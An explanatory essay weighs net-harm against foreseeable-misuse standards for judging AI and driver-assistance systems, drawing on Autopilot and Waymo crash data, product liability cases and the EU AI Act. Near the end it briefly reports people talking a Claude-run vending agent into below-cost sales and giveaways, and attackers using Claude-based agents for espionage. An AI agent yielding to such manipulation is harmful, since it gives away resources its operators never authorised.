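# Net harm or foreseeable misuse: how to judge an AI system that saves many and endangers some

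## What the two standards ask

Some products prevent a great deal of harm but also injure people in ways their makers can predict. A driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises, may prevent many crashes but cause others when drivers stop supervising. Whether such a product is acceptable is an old question in ethics, safety regulation and product liability, the law on who pays when a product injures someone. The question arises again with artificial intelligence because one AI system can serve many purposes, and its maker does not choose which of them a user pursues.

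People commonly use two standards to judge an AI system that saves many and endangers some. Under the *net-harm standard*, a system is acceptable if it reduces total harm. Under the *foreseeable-misuse standard*, the maker must take reasonable steps in design to guard against misuse it can predict, even if the system does more good than harm overall. Misuse here means any use, careless or malicious, outside the maker's stated purpose or instructions.

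The car maker Tesla has defended its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in terms very close to the net-harm standard. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) called it "morally indefensible" not to offer such systems to more drivers, since by the company's account the data show that they save lives. Tesla said the crashes a newspaper had described resulted from serious misuse by the drivers. On this view, the product is justified if it saves lives overall, and drivers are responsible for the remaining crashes.

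The foreseeable-misuse standard comes from product liability law. The Brookings Institution's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* states that manufacturers must make products that are safe when people use them in reasonably foreseeable ways, and it applies the same duty to AI. In a ruling available on FindLaw, a New York appeals court extended the duty of careful design to "any unintended yet reasonably foreseeable use".

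The duty to guard against foreseeable misuse has limits. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a case against Ford in which a driver got out of a vehicle with the engine running and the transmission in drive. The vehicle rolled into a pond, and two passengers drowned. The court ruled for Ford, holding that a manufacturer must eliminate "unreasonable risk of foreseeable injury" but need not guard against all misuse. So someone must show both that the maker could have predicted the misuse and that a reasonable step against it was available. Much of the disagreement between the two standards is about what "reasonable" means.

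### Three cases

Tesla's Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road, but some drivers stop watching. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role.

OxyContin is a slow-release opioid painkiller that some people crush and then snort or inject. Its manufacturer later changed the tablet to make this harder.

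Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model that finds flaws in software, which a defender can repair and an attacker can exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give the model to selected organisations for defensive work and not release it to the public.

### An invented example

The figures in real cases are often disputed, so this section starts with an invented example. Suppose that a driver-assistance system prevents 300 deaths a year but causes 50, because some drivers predictably stop paying attention once the car seems to be managing by itself. Of the 50 people killed, 40 are bystanders and 10 are users of the system. The net saving is 250 lives a year.

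The maker can add one of two safeguards. Each cuts deaths caused by inattention from 50 to 10, but also annoys some drivers so much that they switch the system off and lose its protection. Safeguard A leads a few drivers to do this, and Safeguard B leads many more.

| Version of the system | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused by inattention | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 300 | 50 | 250 |
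| Safeguard A | 280 | 10 | 270 |
| Safeguard B | 240 | 10 | 230 |

Taken literally, the net-harm standard requires only that a system leave fewer people dead than having no system at all. All three versions meet it, so a maker that applied only this test could sell the version without a safeguard and not be at fault. Most people who reason from totals would go further and choose the version with the least harm, which is the one with safeguard A. Compared with the version without a safeguard, it saves 20 fewer lives but prevents 40 deaths from inattention, a net gain of 20 lives.

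The foreseeable-misuse standard also leads to safeguard A, but for a different reason. The maker can predict the inattention and has a feasible way to prevent four fifths of the resulting deaths. Leaving the safeguard out would breach the maker's duty, even though the system saves 250 people without it.

The two standards lead to different judgments of safeguard B. It spares the same 40 people, but 60 others die whom the system would have saved, so the total is worse by 20. Anyone who counts only the total will reject it. A defender of the foreseeable-misuse standard can answer that the maker's design introduced the danger that would kill the 40, but not the ordinary danger of driving without help that kills the 60. A critic can reply that the 60 lose their lives just as the 40 would, and that a maker who knows what safeguard B will do has some part in their deaths too.

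If the foreseeable-misuse standard never counts a step as reasonable when it raises the total number of deaths, it does not require safeguard B, and here it gives the same result as comparing totals. To remain a separate standard, it must sometimes require a safeguard that leads to more deaths than it prevents. But it can hardly require this however many deaths result. If safeguard B left only 100 deaths prevented, for a net saving of 90, few people would call it a reasonable step. The duty to adopt the safeguard ends somewhere between a net saving of 230 lives and one of 90, but the definition alone does not fix the point.

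Safeguards with side effects are fairly common. In a court case over an Autopilot crash, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objected to automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber argued that a car with this feature would brake more often for phantom threats and might be hit from behind. The Chamber was supporting Tesla, but this is still the right kind of objection. Only evidence about a particular safeguard can show whether it resembles A or B.

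### Who misuses the system, and who gets hurt

The inattentive driver in the example is careless, while someone who uses a flaw-finding AI model to break into a hospital's computers is malicious. Both misuses are predictable, but they call for different safeguards. A careless person is not trying to defeat the design, so a single improvement can protect every later user. A malicious person looks for ways around a safeguard, so one that worked last year may fail once attackers have studied it. An attacker can also do more damage than a distracted driver, who usually causes one crash, because the attacker can choose the target and the moment to cause the most harm.

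Plenty of misuse falls between these two. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla owners traded tricks for fooling the sensor that checked for hands on the steering wheel, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. Those owners defeated the safeguard on purpose, though presumably without wanting to hurt anyone. Someone who crushes a painkiller to inject it also acts deliberately, and mainly risks their own health. For a designer, the useful question is often whether the user will work against the safeguard, whatever the motive.

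It also matters who suffers. Unlike bystanders, users chose the product, benefit from it and had at least a chance to read the warnings. In the invented example, 40 of the 50 victims are bystanders, and the driver's acceptance of the terms of use does not justify their deaths. The net-harm standard gives their deaths the same weight as users' deaths. Under the foreseeable-misuse standard, bystander deaths strengthen the case for a safeguard, because bystanders can do little to protect themselves from a stranger's inattention.

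Courts draw the same line, and it greatly affects who recovers money. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. A 2019 crash in Florida, however, killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and still ordered Tesla to pay. If the driver had sued over his own injuries, the same split would have left him with nothing in most American states. Passengers are harder to classify. The two people who drowned in the Ford had chosen to get into the vehicle, but they had no say in how the driver left it.

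### The product, its design and its maker's conduct

Arguments about these systems often go wrong because people are judging different things. One person may be judging whether the product should exist, another whether it should have been designed differently, and a third whether its maker behaved well.

Whether the product should exist depends on how the world with it compares to the baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. In the invented example, this comparison clearly favors keeping the system, since withdrawing it would result in 250 more deaths a year. The foreseeable-misuse standard does not require withdrawal either, because it is a duty about how the product is designed.

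Judging the design means comparing the product with another version of itself. New Jersey Courts, in their text on design defects, quote a leading legal treatise as saying that the basic issue is the manufacturer's failure to adopt a particular design. By that standard, the version without a safeguard does badly against the version with safeguard A, however much better it is than no system at all. Comparing designs can also change the judgment of whether a product should exist at all. The FDA, the US drug regulator, found that the benefits of the original OxyContin no longer outweighed its risks once a version that was harder to abuse gave the same pain relief.

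Conduct covers what the maker knew, what it told its customers and what it did when reports of harm came in. A maker can behave carefully and still produce a defective design. The law allows for this through strict liability. As the Brookings Institution explains, an injured consumer does not have to trace the defect to a particular failure by the manufacturer. A company might also build a sound system but exaggerate in its advertising what the system can do.

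Punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter, depend on a judgement of the defendant's conduct. The Florida jury added $200 million in punitive damages to what Tesla owed. Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, contends in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. That argument could succeed even if the design was defective.

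These judgements are easily confused. In April 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained that even if Tesla prevented 90% of the world's road deaths, it would "still get sued for the 10% who did die". Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026) replied that the plaintiffs allege that the system itself made an error, or that Tesla's marketing led drivers to trust it too far. In the invented example, Musk was speaking of people the system failed to save, who are not in the table, while the plaintiffs say that their relatives belong among the 50. Electrek is a persistent critic of Tesla and each allegation needs its own proof, but the distinction is sound. A large number of lives saved is a strong reason to keep a product on the market, but it does not show that the design was as safe as it reasonably could have been, or that the company described it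 honestly.

### The order of the judgement

Anyone judging a real system must first measure its net effect against a fair baseline, because without one nobody can say whether it saves 250 people or none. They must then determine which misuse the maker could foresee, and in how much detail. Even foreseeable misuse usually involves a free act by somebody else, so they must also decide how far that person's choice relieves the maker of responsibility. Finally, they must decide whether lives saved can outweigh harm to a few, which is the moral question that safeguard B raises.

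Several steps must come before choosing which standard should decide a given case. The first is to compare the design with a safer alternative, as a court would in the Autopilot case. The next is to check whether the safeguard reduces total harm, since people may respond to it by turning to something worse. The maker of a general-purpose AI model must also choose how to release it, because who gets access can matter as much as how the model behaves. The same steps apply to chatbots and image generators, which millions of people already use and whose benefits are often harder to count than lives saved on the road.

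## Measuring the net effect

The 300 prevented deaths a year in the invented example were an assumption. For a real system, nobody can count prevented deaths, because a crash that does not happen leaves no record. Analysts have to estimate them by comparing the crash rate of cars using the system with a baseline rate for the same journeys without it. Most disputes about net effect are about that baseline.

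Automated driving is a useful case because cars log their mileage and serious crashes lead to police reports and insurance claims. Analysts of AI models that attackers might misuse have no such record and must model expected harm instead. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without a driver, while Tesla's Autopilot works with a human driver, so its crash record reflects the performance of both.

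### The case for early deployment

A utilitarian judges a policy by its total consequences. If automated cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, every year of delay causes avoidable deaths, and a regulator who waits for better cars shares responsibility for them. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, quantified this argument in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

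The calculation needs assumptions about decades of future driving. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates each year's deaths in a future with automated cars and in a future without them. The user enters how fast total mileage grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly automated cars spread and whether they lead people to travel more. The user also enters how safe automated cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them.

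Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios for RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which describes two of them. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American mileage after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars go on sale only in 2040. People then adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than with early sale. Early sale saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

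This result depends heavily on how cars improve. In the early-sale scenario, they are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before the cautious regulator's cars go on sale, because the software learns from the miles that owners drive. Kalra and Groves found that waiting might do as well as selling early if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Their model cannot test that judgement because the user chooses its assumptions.

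Kalra also warned that public anger over a crash by even a fairly safe automated car might stop the whole industry, which could lead to the most deaths of all. Kalra therefore placed the right threshold somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

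### The German rule

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry said in its second rule that licensing an automated driving system is not justifiable unless the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The commission called this a positive balance of risks. Its third rule accepts risks that technology cannot remove, as long as the balance is positive.

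Engineers now use the term *positive risk balance*, usually to mean that an automated driver must be no more dangerous overall than a human driver. This is slightly weaker than the commission's wording, but a car that was actually 10% safer would pass either version. Under the commission's rule, a regulator may not license a car that fails the comparison, but may still demand more of a car that passes. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, consider a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient, partly because total risk can fall while the risk to pedestrians rises.

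The commission also required only that a system *promise* less harm. A licensing authority has to decide before the cars have driven very far, so it must rely on a forecast.

### Choosing the baseline

Some roads are much more dangerous than others. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous class of road than on the state's turnpike. A system that people use mainly on freeways will look safe against a national average even if it does nothing to prevent crashes. Waymo's taxis began on city streets, and the company compared them with its benchmark for human drivers on surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, have since used police and mileage data from four states to calculate separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

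The cars differ too. An automated car is usually new and has automatic emergency braking, while the average car on American roads is about 12 years old and may not. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, on which Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety features. New equipment therefore explains very little of Waymo's lead, though it could easily explain all of a small lead.

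Which drivers to compare the machine with is partly a moral question. Under the net-harm standard, the right baseline is whoever would otherwise have been driving. If a robotaxi replaces a professional taxi driver, the baseline should be that professional, but if it takes home someone who would have driven drunk, the comparison should include the drunk driver. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety* that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. A machine that only matches the average driver is therefore worse than a sober and attentive driver. Some people conclude that the baseline should instead leave out drunk drivers, since nobody should be content with a machine that drives like a mixture of sober and drunk people.

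An automated ride may also replace a bus trip, or a journey that nobody would have made. Koopman observes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that public transport is safer per passenger-mile than cars, and that cheap automated rides are likely to increase traffic. If cars become 10% safer per mile but people travel 15% further in them, deaths rise by 3.5%. Companies publish rates per mile, but the net-harm standard concerns total harm.

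All these problems can make an automated system look safer than it is, but crash reporting usually has the opposite effect. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about a quarter of injuries in ordinary crashes never enter the statistics. Companies running driverless cars must report their crashes to the federal regulator, including many that a human driver would settle privately. Comparing the two sets of reports without correcting for this difference will make the automated cars look worse than they are.

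### How many miles it takes

Even with a perfect baseline, road deaths are too rare to show quickly whether an automated fleet is safer. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles. Kalra and Paddock provide formulas for how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate an improvement.

The easiest case is a fleet that has not killed anyone. If its true death rate equaled the human rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−n/74 million). That chance falls to 5% when *n* is three times 74 million, or about 222 million miles. If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate. If there is one death, the required distance rises to about 350 million miles.

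Measuring an improvement of a given size takes much longer. Let H be the human death rate and λ the lower rate of the automated fleet. The number of miles needed is then

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The figure 1.645 limits the chance of finding an improvement that does not exist to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a 20% improvement, λ is 0.8H and the formula comes to about 124 divided by H, which is 9.2 billion miles at one death per 74 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the automated fleet about 99. With fewer miles, the difference could too easily be due to chance. Even detecting a halved death rate would take around a billion miles.

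Proving a 10% improvement in the death rate, the level at which Kalra and Groves would allow cars on sale, would take 41 billion miles of driving. This is about 150 times the distance that Waymo's taxis had driven without a human driver by mid-2026. No company could prove such a small improvement before selling its cars. Under the early-deployment policy, regulators would therefore have to act on a threshold they cannot observe, and in practice they would rely on tests, simulations and the record of less serious crashes.

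Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so analysts can detect a change in them sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% fall in reported injuries. Analysts then infer that deaths have probably fallen as well. Koopman and Widen warn that this inference may fail for a fleet in which every car runs the same software. A faulty update or a city-wide power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once and cause a cluster of deaths that analysts would not have expected from earlier injury figures.

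In a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock reason as if a car's mileage were all anyone knew about it. Developers take many precautions before a car drives in public, and these justify some initial confidence in its safety. The researcher conceded that strong safety claims are still hard to prove, because the final confidence depends so much on the initial confidence.

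### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo has published results for more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares them with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of fault. For each kind of crash, Waymo gives a percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided. Dividing the number avoided by the percentage gives the approximate counts in the table.

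| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |

The intervals here allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exactly known, so the real uncertainty is somewhat wider. The reduction in serious injuries has the widest interval because it is based on about three crashes.

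The results have been stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, which covered Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles and found an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. Kusano works for Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

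In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) objected to the institute's study, arguing that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception. Austin accounts for only about 8% of Waymo's published mileage, so a poor result there would barely change the average, but people in Austin would still have reason to ask for their own figure.

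How safe a system looks also depends on what is counted. Kusano and colleagues found a smaller reduction, 55%, when they counted all police-reported crashes. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its public figures on the most severe outcomes, where its advantage is larger (Waymo, 2025). This is defensible, since severe crashes do most of the harm, but it makes the less flattering comparison harder to see. Raw counts can make a system look more dangerous than it is. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell.

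Waymo's cars have not been proven to kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths over 271 million miles, too few to support a firm comparison. Koopman criticizes the industry for claiming success before it has statistical confidence about deaths, and adds that every software update or new service area makes past data less useful. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. These figures therefore don't show how the cars would perform on an icy country road.

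The evidence of a net benefit is strong for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates. The human baseline would have to be more than five times too high to explain away the 82% reduction, and three times too high to explain away the insurers' 68%. None of the known problems looks large enough, because the company compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and the claims study allowed for newer cars. The record also weakens the case for selling cars that are only slightly better than average. Waymo had already cut injury crashes by about 80% after 7.1 million miles, while Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles each year. This suggests that a company could make large safety gains, at least on mapped city streets, without first selling its cars to millions of people.

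### Tesla's supervised systems and the risk subsidy

Cars with driver assistance usually also have automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the assistance is on. Suppose older cars have 100 crashes over some distance, emergency braking cuts this to 80, and switching on automated steering raises it to 90. The maker can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than the older cars, yet the steering feature causes 10 crashes that the same cars would have avoided with it off. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the gain from one technology offsets the harm done by another.

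To detect a risk subsidy, an analyst has to compare the same cars with the feature on and off. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), the traffic researcher Noah Goodall made this comparison for Tesla's Autopilot and found a slightly lower crash rate with it on. Koopman and Widen say his analysis found a crash rate 11% higher with the feature on, but the 11% figure comes from an adjustment for drivers' ages. Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older, and few belong to the youngest group of drivers, who crash most. Adjusting for age therefore raised the estimated crash rate by 11%, whether Autopilot was on or off.

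Goodall started with Tesla's quarterly safety reports for July 2018 to March 2021, which gave separate crash rates for driving with Autopilot and for driving with only the active safety features, such as emergency braking. On average, the rate was 43% lower with Autopilot. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on fast roads. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of the miles without it.

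Goodall therefore estimated crash rates with and without Autopilot on the same mix of roads. For early 2021, Tesla's reports implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it, a reduction of 51%. In a national study of 3,500 drivers, crashes were about twice as frequent per mile off freeways as on them, and 28% of the driving was on freeways. With that mix of roads, the rate with Autopilot rises to 38.6 and the rate without it only to 49.5, so the reduction shrinks to 22%. Across all eleven quarters, the reduction shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot on.

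Even the 10% is doubtful. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are risky moments, and they may use it less in bad weather. Both habits would make Autopilot look safer than it is. Tesla counted crashes in which Autopilot had switched off less than five seconds before impact, but that only partly corrects for this.

Goodall may also have corrected too much. Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. Goodall used a broader category of severe and police-reportable crashes, which seemed the closest match to Tesla's description. In the same national study, crashes that set off an airbag were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere, at 29 and 26 per 100 million miles. With those rates, the correction for road type would disappear and Autopilot would keep its large advantage. But these rates come from only about ten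 crashes, so they are weak evidence too.

Tesla's reports gave miles per crash without the number of crashes or the total mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate a proper interval. Its later figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how in January 2022 the company revised its past reports, corrected some double counting and replaced its three categories with two, Autopilot on and Autopilot off. Without a separate category for active safety features, it is harder to hold emergency braking constant.

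In 2026 Elon Musk went much further, claiming that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which also requires supervision, is ten times safer than human drivers. Electrek called the claim false. Comparing the software with human drivers in general would in any case mix its effect with those of newer cars, older drivers and easier roads, and could conceal a risk subsidy.

Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence of a net benefit for injuries in the cities where it operates, but only tentative evidence for deaths. Tesla's published record for Autopilot supports no firm claim. The feature may prevent crashes, make little difference, or cause crashes that don't show in the figures because emergency braking prevents others. Tesla argues that withholding Autopilot would be indefensible, but this assumes that Autopilot saves lives, which outsiders cannot confirm. The company could settle much of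 the dispute by publishing crash counts and mileage by type of road for the same cars with Autopilot on and off.

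## Deciding which misuse counts as foreseeable

The foreseeable-misuse standard covers only misuse that a maker can reasonably predict, not every misuse it can imagine. American courts and safety engineers have spent decades working out what counts as reasonably predictable, and the European Union has borrowed the engineers' wording for its AI law.

### The rule in *Larsen*

The American rule goes back to *Larsen v. General Motors*, a 1968 federal appeals court decision. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. He claimed that the steering's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors argued that it had no duty to make its cars safe in a collision, because colliding was not what it built them for. Another federal appeals court had accepted the same argument two years earlier.

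The *Larsen* court rejected it. Crashes are a frequent and inevitable result of ordinary driving, even though nobody buys a car to crash it. The court cited estimates that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A maker that knows this must take reasonable care to limit the injuries, but it need not build a car that protects people in every crash. Most American courts eventually followed *Larsen*.

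The court's reasoning about crashes also applies to misuse, even though a crash is not always misuse, since a careful driver can be hit by someone else. The court asked what would predictably happen once people drove the cars, whatever the maker intended, and it looked at all cars together. Any one driver will probably get home safely tonight, but the industry can be certain that some will not. Rare misuse also becomes predictable when a product is used enough. If one chatbot conversation in ten million is a request for help with a serious crime, a company whose chatbot has 100 million conversations a day should expect about ten such requests every day.

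### The definitions in standards and European law

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" comes from engineering standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its guide for people who write safety standards, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. ISO's machinery standard gives examples such as operators losing concentration, reacting by reflex when something goes wrong, taking the easiest way of doing a job, or keeping a machine running because they are under pressure. A designer can check a new machine against this list before anyone has misused it. ISO's standard for medical devices adds that foreseeable misuse can be intentional.

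The EU's AI Act has a similar definition, reproduced in the Digital Policy Alert database of digital regulation. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The mention of other systems matters because another program may feed an AI system inputs that its maker never planned for. Otherwise the definition is less helpful than ISO's, because it explains foreseeable misuse as the result of foreseeable behaviour and leaves whoever applies it to decide which behaviour is foreseeable.

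The Act uses this definition mainly in Article 9, which covers only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists surgical robots. Cars mostly fall outside Article 9 because they have their own approval rules. The Commission's *Article 9*, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires the provider (the Act's usual word for the maker) to evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

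The provider's duties after that are less clear. One paragraph requires measures against the risks "identified pursuant to point (a)", and point (a) mentions only intended use, so a provider could argue that it must study misuse but need not act on it. However, a later paragraph requires the provider to use design to reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated, including those of misuse. This wider reading is more convincing, since evaluating a danger would achieve little if the provider could then ignore it. Other articles of the Act also require instructions that warn of foreseeable misuse, and human oversight that guards against it.

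The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs when injured people can claim compensation, and it treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The preamble says this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. It adds that a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe.

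The directive and the AI Act use "reasonable" differently. Under the AI Act, the maker must ask whether it could reasonably have predicted the behaviour, and a crime can be easy to predict. Under the directive's preamble, it also matters whether the misuse itself was unreasonable. A driver whose attention wanders is clearly covered. Someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital is behaving unreasonably however predictable the attack was, so the victims would have a harder case. They might still win, because a preamble only guides judges. But the directive supports claims about careless misuse much more firmly than claims about malicious misuse. The American rule is closer to the AI Act, since the New York court spoke of any unintended but reasonably foreseeable use.

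Foreseeability alone does not create a duty under any of these rules. A knife maker can predict stabbings, but nobody expects it to sell blunt knives. American courts often decide whether the maker should have done more by using the risk-utility test, which compares the design with a feasible alternative.

### Evidence that the maker could have known

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of a model. Developers can draw on evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the development team, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

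Past incidents are usually the best evidence because their dates show whether people had misused a similar product before this one went on sale. If they had, the maker can hardly claim surprise, even if the earlier product was another company's. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counts 1,349 reports in the AI Incident Database by the end of January 2026, though many of them describe accidents rather than misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, most likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) based on its Claude model for cyber-espionage. Since that report, no company selling a capable coding agent could plausibly say it had not expected spies to try the same thing.

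A maker can therefore foresee more over time. A company that keeps updating its software cannot rely forever on what it knew at launch. Article 9 requires providers to review risks throughout a system's life, using data they collect after sale.

The maker's own tests are also strong evidence, but using them as evidence can discourage testing. A company that tests thoroughly finds more ways to misuse its product, and each finding could later be used in court to prove that it knew. The law addresses this by holding makers to what a reasonably careful one would have discovered, so a company that chose not to test can't plead ignorance.

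A new product may have no history of misuse, so judging what is foreseeable depends more on how easy the misuse is and how much people stand to gain from it. Crushing a slow-release painkiller takes seconds and makes a dose meant for many hours available at once. People have a motive to do it because they are addicted or can sell the drug on the street. A manufacturer could have worked this out before the first report of abuse. The Tesla owners who wedged an orange into the steering wheel also had an easy method and an obvious reason, since the warnings to keep their hands on the wheel annoyed them. Difficulty gives less protection when the reward is large, as with breaking into a bank's computers, which is hard but which skilled people will spend months attempting.

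Marketing can make misuse more likely by overstating what a product can do. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that the name may lead drivers to trust the system too much. Under the AI Act, promotional material also helps define a system's intended purpose. If an advertisement shows people using a product in a certain way, that use counts as intended rather than as misuse, even if the manual forbids it.

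### Hindsight

Once something has happened, it seems to have been predictable all along. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and it is a serious problem for courts, because a jury hears about a misuse only after it has hurt someone.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much hindsight affects judgments about precautions. They asked one group whether a city should hire operators to tend a bridge over the coming winter, when ice might cause a flood. Two other groups, acting as jurors after ice had destroyed the bridge, considered the same expert evidence and decided whether the city should have hired the operators. A judge warned one of these groups about hindsight. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of the people judging in advance wanted the city to hire operators, while 56.9% of the jurors thought it should have. The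 judge's warning made no significant difference.

Some increase is rational, because a bridge's destruction is a little evidence that the danger was greater than the experts thought. But one flood cannot justify a gap of 33 percentage points, and the city could only act on what it knew beforehand.

Since a warning does not seem to work, a court may do better to focus on evidence from before the harm, such as earlier complaints, test results and the maker's internal discussion of the risk. It could also judge how the maker reached its decision. In many countries, courts already treat company directors this way, and will not usually second-guess a business decision that a director made honestly and with adequate information. Extending this protection to AI makers has a drawback, because the people at risk from a product, unlike a company's shareholders, never chose the company's management.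 A maker might also produce an impressive file and then sell a careless design, so its records are good evidence of what it could foresee but do not show that its response was reasonable.

### How broadly to describe the misuse

Whether misuse was foreseeable also depends on how broadly someone describes it. "People will use this model to do harm" is true of every capable model, so a description that broad makes all misuse foreseeable and the maker always at fault. A defendant can instead describe the misuse too narrowly, making it seem unforeseeable. It was easy to predict that some Tesla drivers would hang a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor that measured only force, even if no engineer there pictured an orange.

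*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. Anthropic improved the system, but when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it in its own offices, the agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. After the first trial, Anthropic could certainly predict that people would talk the agent into bad deals, though Gardhouse and colleagues would be right to say that the researchers could not have anticipated any particular trick. A designer can guard against such deals without predicting the trick, for example by making the agent ask a person before it gives anything away.

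The most useful description of a misuse is therefore just detailed enough to suggest a design change. Article 9 has a similar limit, since it concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This rule of thumb does not settle cases where a maker can predict a misuse quite precisely but knows of no design that would prevent it. The misuse is still foreseeable, and the maker has to decide whether to release the product and to whom.

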